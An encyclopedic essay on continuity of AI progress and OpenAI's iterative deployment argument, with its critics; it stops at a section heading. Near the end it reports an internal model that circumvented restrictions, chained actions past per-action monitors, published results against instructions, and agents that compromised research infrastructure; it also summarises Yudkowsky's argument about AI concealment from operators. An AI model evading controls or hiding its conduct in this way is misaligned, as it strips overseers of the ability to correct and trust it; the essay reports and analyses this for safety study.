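# The assumption of continuous AI progress at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its critics

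## What it means for AI progress to be continuous

AI progress is continuous if AI systems become more capable gradually, with no sudden leap from systems that can do little to systems that can do nearly everything. Researchers have argued for decades over whether progress will be continuous. The question matters in practice because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built the assumption that it will be into their published thinking on safety. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

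Their models are mostly large neural networks, programs that engineers train on examples and feedback instead of writing the rules by hand. The inputs to AI progress are the computing power and data used in training, and the time researchers spend finding better ways to train. A developer decides how much of each to use, but it learns how capable the resulting model is only by testing it. General capability means performance across many kinds of task, rather than just one, such as chess.

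Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, though the two developers set the threshold differently. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) loosely describes it as "generally smarter than humans". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, defines it more exactly as a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

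Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that an aligned system is trying to do what people want it to do. By this definition, incompetence is a separate problem from misalignment, and the systems that worry safety researchers most are highly competent but trying to do something other than what people want.

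Developers learn about their systems partly by releasing them to people outside the company. In iterative deployment, a developer releases successive systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In staged release, the developer publishes a single model in steps, for example in progressively larger versions, and watches for harm between steps.

All of this relies on some resemblance between one system and the next. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model cannot help a criminal break into a power company's network. That result is useful for planning only if the next model will be a modest improvement on this one. Shah and colleagues consider the extreme case, a single step from current chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete, and think it very likely that their plan would then miss some major problem. Katja Grace, who runs the research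 project AI Impacts, said in Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) that if a fast explosion of intelligence is likely, people may have to prepare beforehand anything they want in place after it. A planner who expects jumps therefore has reason to work on methods that should hold for systems nobody can yet build, while one who expects small steps can keep measuring and correcting along the way.

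### The older argument over sudden gains

The dispute about continuity and the idea of learning from half-good systems are both older than OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture printed by IBM, I. J. Good (1959) thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". In nuclear physics, a lump of uranium below a certain size does very little, while a slightly larger one sustains a chain reaction. If the comparison held, Good expected the world to pass very quickly from having no good machines to having large numbers of excellent ones. A machine good enough to design a better one, which he thought would cost perhaps $100 million, would set off what he called an "explosion". He suggested that researchers work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers,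 because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The best-known modern case for gradual gains is Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" means the passage from AI of limited importance to AI that outclasses humanity. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI first, and that version would already transform the world. He made the claim measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Investors have a reason to build the weaker version first. If a sum of money can train an AI capable of taking over the world, half that sum could probably, six months earlier, have trained one that would transform it, and an investor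 would have wanted the six months of profit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had argued for abrupt gains for years, went through Paul Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then debated it live. The record of their exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is tired and irritable in places, but its objections are precise. Yudkowsky accepted that precursors always exist. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, for example, there was a pile that almost did. But he denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none flew as the Flyer did at a fifth of the speed. Similarly, no earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

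Yudkowsky's favourite example was that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet. Christiano answered in his essay that evolution did not optimise chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers optimise for it at every stage, and the qualities engineers optimise tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the evidence without offering any in its place. Regardless of what evolution optimised for, he argued, adding a small number of genes to an ape produced a creature that could eventually build nuclear plants, so the space of possible minds must contain places where a small change produces a large gain in generality. AI research might miss those places for a while, but nothing guarantees that it will.

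Yudkowsky's examples show that the inference can fail. Christiano did not really contest this, and presented his view as a claim about what is typical. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still put about a one-in-three chance on a fast takeoff. But he asked where the suddenness would come from. He argued that while AI contributes less to AI research than humans do, its contribution grows at some ordinary rate. When it overtakes humans, it should still be growing at roughly that rate, doubling its impact in about a year, and he saw no reason for the doubling time to drop to seconds at that point. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the quantities involved, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of this growth would be.

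Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a bet that would settle their disagreement, but their views are closer than the labels suggest. Even Christiano, the gradualist, guessed in the interview with Filan that only one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might give a good chance to a gap of a single month.

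### Four senses of "continuous"

Part of the trouble is that "continuous" covers four claims, and each of them can be true while another is false.

The simplest sense is continuity in calendar time, meaning that capability this month is close to capability last month. This is a claim about speed, and it is what most people understand when someone calls progress "gradual". Researchers long added to the confusion by calling Christiano's position "slow takeoff", although he expects AI to have large effects sooner than his opponents do. One forum post criticising the term is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where any point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. In Tom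 Davidson's model, which the post discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and clearly superhuman systems follow within a year.

AI progress is continuous relative to inputs when a modest increase in computing power and research effort brings a modest increase in capability, however quickly the increases follow one another. Google DeepMind assumes that progress is approximately continuous in this sense. So the jumps that matter for its plan are gains in capability far larger than one would expect from the growth in inputs.

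A sensible way to measure such a jump is to estimate how much the old method's inputs would have to grow for it to match the new one. The last part of the 2021 conversation includes an example. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and Yudkowsky at first thought this refuted Christiano's view. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, pointed out that its scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores means little, and that the better question was how many more frames the older method would have needed to catch up. Christiano agreed that frames were the better measure, and an outside estimate was that the older method would have needed about four times as many.

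The fourfold improvement was less dramatic than it sounded. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of perhaps four times and two times on the same test, and few people had been working on it. His general claim, as Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) record it, was that giant jumps are rare where many people are already making steady progress, and that large sums of money attract many people. Yudkowsky asked whether the whole view depended on AGI arriving through a crowded, well-funded line of research and never through a neglected one. Christiano said that something like that was essential to it. The case for continuity relative to inputs therefore depends partly on where investment goes, and a major AI application from a thinly staffed field would count against it.

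Whether progress is continuous also depends on what counts as an input. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses a measure called effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms that run on it. This suits his forecasting but changes what "continuous" means. If a researcher finds a trick that makes training a hundred times more efficient, capability jumps relative to computing power alone but stays on the old curve relative to effective compute, because that measure counts the trick as an input. Anyone can make progress look continuous by counting enough of the unexpected improvements as inputs. Google DeepMind's version counts research effort, which a developer can plan and budget for, so a discovery can still be a jump.

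Another kind of continuity is between successive released models. This is the kind the public sees, and it depends on the developer's publishing habits as much as on the technology. In 2021 Yudkowsky described Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, as having popped into existence one day at a surprisingly high level. Christiano answered that such models improve steadily as developers scale them up. Both could be right, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he explained that he was comparing Codex with earlier products on the market, not with prototypes inside OpenAI. If a company trains six models in a row, each a little better, and releases only the first and the last, the public sees a leap even though progress was continuous.

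In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He also attributes progress, at a high level, to increasing computing power. A big difference between two systems is compatible with continuity relative to inputs if it comes from a big increase in computing. His remark that large training runs are experiments, and that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them, fits less well with continuity.

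Finally, progress can be continuous or discontinuous in its effects on the world, and large gains in capability often have small effects. OpenAI noted in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life went on much as before after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can hold a conversation well enough to seem human. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021 about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Unlike its predecessor, it was good enough to start replacing other methods, but it had changed little outside the laboratory, because designing a vaccine already took only a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic.

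Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay on trend, at perhaps 5 percent a year, until an AI system killed everyone. Christiano's measure, the doubling of world output, also tracks economic growth. Reading it as a measure of capability misrepresents both men's views, since Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would keep even very capable systems from showing up in output figures. Steady economic growth therefore gives safety planners only weak evidence about what the newest system can do.

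### Capability as a function of inputs

A little notation keeps calendar time and inputs apart. Let x stand for the inputs to AI progress, rolled into one number, let t stand for time, and let C be general capability on some agreed scale. Inputs change over time, so capability at time t is C(x(t)). The chain rule of calculus then splits the speed of progress into two factors:

dC/dt = (dC/dx) × (dx/dt)

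The factor dC/dx is the rate at which capability increases with inputs, and dx/dt is the rate at which inputs grow over time. Assuming that progress is continuous relative to inputs restricts only dC/dx. If dx/dt is huge, capability can be smooth in x and still rise almost vertically in t.

To be useful for planning, continuity has to mean a limit on how steeply AI capabilities can rise, such as a maximum number of points that a test score can gain each time inputs double. A planner could then use the current system's score to work out the highest score the next system could get from a given increase in inputs. Mathematical continuity is too weak for this because a continuous curve can still be very steep. It also describes unbroken curves, while a developer trains a finite number of models.

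In the simplest case, capability C rises by one point each time inputs x double, so C = log₂ x. Suppose inputs double once a year in one world and once a month in another, and that danger begins four points above the present level.

| | Inputs double every year | Inputs double every month |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of inputs in 12 months | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| Capability gained in 12 months | 1 point | 12 points |
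| Capability gained per doubling | 1 point | 1 point |
| Time until the danger level | 4 years | 4 months |

The curve of capability against inputs is the same in both worlds and has no jumps, and the developer can count on four doublings of warning in either. The warning's usefulness depends on how many months those doublings take. A team that needs three months to test a system and repair its faults has ample time in the slower world. In the faster one, the frontier has moved three points by the time the repairs are done, and one point remains. The monthly column shows how little the assumption rules out. It is not a forecast, since a 4,096-fold increase in a year is extreme.

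In a real jump, one doubling might bring five points instead of one. The developer would then go from four points below the danger level to one point above it in a single step, in both the slower and the faster world. Slowing down in calendar time would give the team longer to think before that step, but it would not give them an intermediate system to learn from. On the same scale, EfficientZero's fourfold saving equals two doublings, or two points at once.

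The second example concerns what C should measure. Many important tasks consist of a chain of steps in which one bad mistake ruins the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the system must get all of them right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds with probability p, the system completes the task with probability p²⁰. The table also includes a 100-step task for comparison.

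| Success on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 12 percent | less than 0.01 percent |
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 97 percent | 54 percent | 5 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |

Between the top and bottom rows, the system's success rate on a single step rises by nine percentage points, while its success rate on the 20-step task rises from one in eight to four in five. This is a threshold effect, in which a small gain in an underlying ability makes a large difference to what a system can do. The formula is continuous, and the steep rise comes entirely from multiplying the success rates of the steps.

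Combining the two examples shows how success on the whole task changes as inputs grow. Suppose the failure rate on a single step starts at 40 percent and halves with each doubling of inputs. The success rate on the whole task then starts at 0.004 percent and rises with successive doublings to 1.2, 12, 36, 60 and 78 percent. Someone who tested the system at the first two points would have correctly recorded that it could not do the task, but three doublings after the second test it succeeds more often than not. A developer who tracked the single-step failure rate would have predicted this, provided that it knew which steps made up the task and that the halving would continue.

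The model is crude and leaves out factors that can move the threshold in either direction. Real systems can notice an error and go back, which raises the success rate for the whole chain at any given level of skill. Some tasks also allow many attempts. A system that completes the 20 steps only 12 percent of the time has a better than 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, so where failure does no harm, the threshold comes much earlier than the table suggests. Where a single failure rules out another attempt, the threshold comes later and more abruptly. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment concerns a case where one failure is final. He argued that an AI system that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious at all, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act. A small improvement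 in the ability to hide would then change the system's conduct completely, and the operators would have seen no milder version of it beforehand.

Measures that start at zero are another complication. The score on a task stays at zero until a program can complete it. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts distinguishes these first appearances from breaks in a curve that was already rising, and regards the latter as quite rare. The distinction is fair, but it will not reassure someone worried about the first appearance of a particular dangerous skill.

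Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison fits the same notation and shows how a limit on steepness can fail altogether. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons per old one. After n generations the population has changed by a factor of kⁿ. With k at 0.999, ten thousand generations shrink it to about one part in 22,000. With k at 1.001, they multiply it by about 22,000. For any fixed n this is still a continuous function of k, so small enough changes in k would lead gradually from one outcome to the other. But those changes have to be smaller when there are more generations, and with no limit on n the curve jumps at exactly k = 1.

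The comparison also applies to AI systems that help build better AI systems, as Yudkowsky intended. Christiano's essay claimed that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and nobody in the exchange denied that. They disagreed about how long before, and Yudkowsky thought that a month, or even an hour, would satisfy the claim. Whether people can follow the transition depends on how many rounds of improvement happen between human inspections. If there are few, a system just past the threshold behaves much like one just short of it, and people have time to notice the difference. If there are thousands, inspectors may see a system that barely improves itself and, at their next visit, one far more capable than they are, even though progress between the visits was mathematically continuous.

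### The documents at issue

- 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model, and at first holds it back, citing concerns about malicious uses.
- February 2023: OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which already describes the first AGI as a point along a continuum of intelligence.
- March 2025: OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* appears, with the company's account of how its view of AGI changed and of its approach to GPT-2.
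- April 2025: Shah and colleagues publish *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which lists approximate continuity among the background assumptions of Google DeepMind's plan.

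## OpenAI's argument that releasing AI systems makes later ones safer

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, sets out the principles behind its safety work. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, a developer can do little with weak systems except practice for the leap, so it should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2 this way in 2019, but Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, rejects that account. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks a developer makes the next one safe by learning from the current one.

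OpenAI did not set the argument out formally, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. Most of what a developer learns about one system also holds for the next.
3. Some of what it needs to learn comes to light only when people use the system for real purposes.
4. The harm that happens in the meantime is bearable.

If all four are true, then "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", as OpenAI put it.

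The first premise rules out very little by itself, because a series of systems can include one that is vastly more capable than the one before it. OpenAI compared steady improvement with one great leap, which leaves out the cases in between, where systems keep improving but some steps are much bigger than others. A developer can rely on lessons from earlier systems only if the steps are small in the respects that matter for safety, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

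OpenAI itself hedged that premise, calling insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It was also wary of assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. In the same post it described chain-of-thought models, which reason in writing before they answer, as a new paradigm that it wanted to make safe by studying real use. So OpenAI was recommending learning from released systems when, by its own account, old lessons were less reliable than usual. The recommendation is still consistent, since a new kind of system gives a developer more reason to collect fresh evidence. But the safety of the first release in a new paradigm has to come mostly from tests the developer ran beforehand, and much less from what it learned from the previous product.

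The fourth premise also has a limit, because OpenAI foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits. It might test such models in secure settings, offer them only to trusted users, or release things the AI had made but not the AI itself. It also thought the best time to act was before a risk had fully materialised. The conclusion therefore depends on how a developer recognises when a model has become too dangerous to learn from in public. For that, OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need.

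### The same view in 2023, and the problem of waiting

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement OpenAI published in February 2023, already contained most of this case. OpenAI wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them, because a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and put regulation in place. Deploying weaker versions first would also leave fewer situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right. OpenAI thought planning without such experience would be very hard, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

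OpenAI was more open about speed in its 2023 statement than in the one that followed. It expected the transition to go quickly in its final stages even if it started slowly, and thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. OpenAI said it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted.

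Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied the following month in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system, wait until society had adjusted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in that it did not do years of research in secret and release the results all at once.

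His objection would hold even if AI progress had no jumps, since smooth progress can still be too fast to learn from. OpenAI's argument has no premise about how long the learning takes, so it cannot show that releasing often will "give society time to adapt", one of the benefits OpenAI lists for iterative deployment.

### Whether lessons carry over to the next system

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI could count on this, since some of its systems might differ greatly from anything it had deployed before. He also found it strange that OpenAI wanted to rely less on theory, since a developer has reason to use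 every tool it has.

OpenAI has since produced evidence on Trager's point. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to forecast a new model's behaviour. Researchers take real user conversations with the current model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. They then count how often the new model misbehaves in these replies and treat the result as a forecast. This makes the second premise testable, because the method uses conversations with one system to forecast the behaviour of the next.

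In the technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Some of these became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, and the simulation had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 such cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, correctly predicted the direction in 7 of the 13.

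For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a cruder forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better, partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many of them. This similarity between neighbouring versions is good evidence for OpenAI's premise under exactly the conditions Trager described. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation beat the cruder forecast 8 times.

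In their worst miss, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web-browsing tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, and estimated that with a perfect simulation no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, the error is an engineering problem, and users did not change their habits much with the new model.

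These results concern common and fairly mild failures in closely related models. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and warns that people may use a much more capable model differently. When it ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent conversations. OpenAI therefore learned something from its latest release that it could not have learned from older public data, though the public data alone gave much of the accuracy.

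Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts the premise for a different reason. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he agreed that nobody should expect AI to go instantly from little use to improving itself, but he expected "phase changes", points at which the precautions that worked for one model stop working for the next or no longer match the new threats. He named GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as plausible past examples and thought the most important ones were still to come.

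Mowshowitz did not measure any of these cases, and a model can feel new to its users without breaking any trend. But by "phase change" he means a threshold effect, and a precaution can fail at some point even when progress is smooth. Low forecast error rates in the GPT-5 series are weak evidence against such an effect, because forecasts about neighbouring models cannot show whether a safeguard is close to failing.

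### What release reveals, and who pays for it

OpenAI has a strong reason to think it can learn things from real use that it cannot learn from laboratory tests. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of things people do with it.

If a model fails badly in one conversation out of ten million, a developer that tests a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the developer then releases the model in a product that handles a billion conversations, the failure will happen about a hundred times, and the developer has a good chance of noticing it.

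The same arithmetic supports the critics, because each of those hundred failures affects somebody. Developers can learn from a hundred rude answers without doing much harm, but a single answer that gives someone real help with a biological weapon may do more harm than society can bear. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public", which he thought no other industry would be allowed to do.

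Chaudhry's charge is too broad for the products OpenAI was selling in March 2025, whose failures mostly did little harm, but it applies to the models OpenAI said it might have to restrict. Developers cannot learn by trial and error about a harm that must never happen, so for the gravest risks they must make a model safe before releasing it. OpenAI accepts this in principle in its post, but the slogan that deployment aids safety does not convey it.

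To limit the harm from mistakes, OpenAI chose to stack several defences, so that an accident would require all of them to fail. The protection this gives depends on whether the defences fail independently. If four independent defences each miss one problem in ten, only one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. Mowshowitz expects them to fail together, because the skills that get a capable system past one defence will mostly get it past the others. If they always failed together, four defences would be no better than one, and a tenth of the problems would get through. He still favours using them, particularly against misuse and odd accidents, where a developer can fail early and recover.

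He also distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment. In closed deployment, only the developer's staff or a small group use the model, so the developer has far better options if something goes wrong and can be bolder while still acting responsibly. OpenAI's argument hardly distinguishes the two, though its third premise is compatible with either. Internal use reveals some failures, while public release brings in a wider range of users but also exposes more kinds of people to harm.

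Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, thought the post felt like "marketing". He told Nolan it was an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation. Mowshowitz also thinks iterative deployment is primarily a business decision, but he supports it for now, provided that developers use it partly to find out when to stop. He considers it essentially a coincidence that the business case and the safety case agree. A company that makes money from every release has little incentive to look for the point at which it should stop.

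### ChatGPT and the speed of the field

OpenAI illustrated the disagreement with ChatGPT, whose release it called a "Rorschach test". It wrote that people who expected a sudden leap saw the release as a setback for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Mowshowitz thinks this misses what ChatGPT did. In his view it was above all a starting gun, setting off a huge increase in the use of language models and in spending on them. It also brought OpenAI money and attention and helped turn it into a product company. He leaves open whether these effects were good overall, but they would have followed whether or not progress was continuous. Releases also help competitors, who can study a public model or train their own on its outputs. They set a precedent too, because once one company releases models the moment they are ready, others do the same.

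In the notation used earlier, continuity is a claim about dC/dx, while ChatGPT raised dx/dt for the whole industry. Someone could agree with OpenAI about how smooth progress is and still think that releasing ChatGPT made the world less safe, because it left less time between one level of capability and the next. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe.

Alexander had made the same complaint about OpenAI's earlier work, focusing on the time left to solve alignment. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was something of an overreaction, but if the forecast was right, researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Releasing a chatbot could shorten that time whether or not the chatbot itself was dangerous.

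He then guessed, from debates he had heard, why thoughtful people at OpenAI might disagree. They might believe that careful companies have a lead over careless ones, and that it is better to use the lead later, when researchers can study really dangerous systems, than to use it now on chatbots. They might hope that an early, frightening but limited accident would make governments act while there was still time. Or they might think that if researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, later progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and noticeable. Otherwise, a fairly capable AI might find those improvements itself and improve very quickly.

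Alexander doubted all of this. OpenAI's lead had lasted only a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The alignment researchers he talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. The plan also relied on companies behaving well later, just as their products became most valuable. He had no specific answer to the argument about computing power, which is the best of the three. The idea is that making discoveries now that could otherwise cause a jump later would make future progress more continuous. Its weakness is that nobody knows how many such discoveries remain, or whether research now uses them up or uncovers more.

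In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase, which is a fairer test of its own conduct. A release that speeds up both could pass or fail, depending on which it speeds up more. But OpenAI gave no way of measuring the ratio, and in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it wrote that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace.

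### A test case from inside OpenAI

The most detailed example of the method comes from July 2026. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work for very long periods without supervision, and had announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI's staff began using the model under monitoring.

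The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user. This one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In other cases it took a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to a result OpenAI would never have approved. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, so they missed these cases.

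OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, which improved its behavior. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the incidents they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. OpenAI concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

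The case is strong evidence for the third premise. OpenAI had looked for problems before deployment and missed these, then found them because people used the model for real work. The new tests were also useful, since OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests drawn from real incidents, it also behaved better in actual use. The replay is less reassuring, because OpenAI was mostly checking its safeguards against failures it already knew about.

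The case counts against the second premise. The old tests and controls were adequate for models that gave up easily, but not for a more persistent one. The weak points in the restrictions had presumably been there all along. Greater persistence is the kind of ordinary, gradual improvement that developers want, and it was enough to defeat a safeguard that had looked sound with the previous model. Trager and Mowshowitz had both predicted something like this in general terms.

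The episode does not support public release either. It was closed iterative deployment in Mowshowitz's sense, and the outcome was tolerable because few people had access and OpenAI could switch the model off. Even so, the model once published results outside the company against its instructions, and other people had built on them before OpenAI withdrew them. This seems to have caused no harm, but it was a small example of an action a developer could not undo.

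In at least one of the cases OpenAI described, the model was also easier to catch because it had stated in its comments and written reasoning that it was getting around a control. But Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI was less and less able to rely on reading a model's reasoning, partly because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing out their reasoning.

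OpenAI disclosed in September that on 20 July, the day it published its report, it had shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had not been monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools. OpenAI had learned from internal use that capable models look for ways around their restrictions, but that knowledge had not yet protected the systems in which it trained and tested its models. The incident also showed that the original argument is incomplete, because it counts only the harm from deployed systems and a model can do damage during training or testing, before the developer has anything to deploy.

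In 2025, a LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's essay *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* pointed out a related ambiguity. OpenAI's promise to restrict risky models, which sounds like a plan for keeping dangerous tools away from criminals, would also let the company keep using a model it knew to be misaligned internally, with safeguards in place, for useful safety research. OpenAI was more cautious than that in July, when it paused access and retrained the model before resuming use. But internal use under monitoring is now an ordinary part of its method, which therefore depends on the monitoring working.

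### OpenAI's position since

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI still expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress. It described two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and society has time to adapt using the usual policy tools. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen. OpenAI applied the first view to AI of roughly late-2025 capability and wanted almost all uses of it to face little extra regulation. On the second, it called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and thought the field might have to consider slowing down as it got closer to building systems that improve themselves. It added that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it reliably.

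The learning argument fits the first school well. In the second, systems arrive faster than people can learn from them, and OpenAI proposed coordination between governments where it had earlier proposed feedback from users. OpenAI's forecasts also show how hard it is to tell in advance which category the next system belongs to. In the same post, it predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Its result on the Erdős conjecture came about six months after the post. One surprise does not prove a jump relative to inputs, but a developer that expects small steps should be able to predict roughly how big the next one will be.

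Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman 2026). He called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, and said society has to understand and absorb each new level of capability, which takes time. That is close to Alexander's position, though Altman did not promise to wait for society to do so. He also said that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company would at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

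One such period came that August, though governments were not involved. After the security incident, and with early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The restrictions slowed work on Astra more than OpenAI's work overall. In the week after OpenAI tightened security further, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but OpenAI estimated that researchers made up about 85 percent of the difference by moving work to other models.

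By September OpenAI was saying that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and would slow or stop development if it could not safeguard its systems. Pachocki believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. At the end of November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

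## The dispute over OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release

In its March 2025 post arguing for learning from released systems, OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as an example of how it had behaved when it still expected AGI to arrive in a leap. Miles Brundage, who helped plan GPT-2's release, thinks this account is wrong.

Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back matters for policy as well as for the historical record. If it acted on a mistaken theory of AI progress, giving up the theory removes the reason for that kind of caution. But if it feared misuse, a developer that expects smooth progress could have just as good a reason to hold a model back.

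### The releases of 2019

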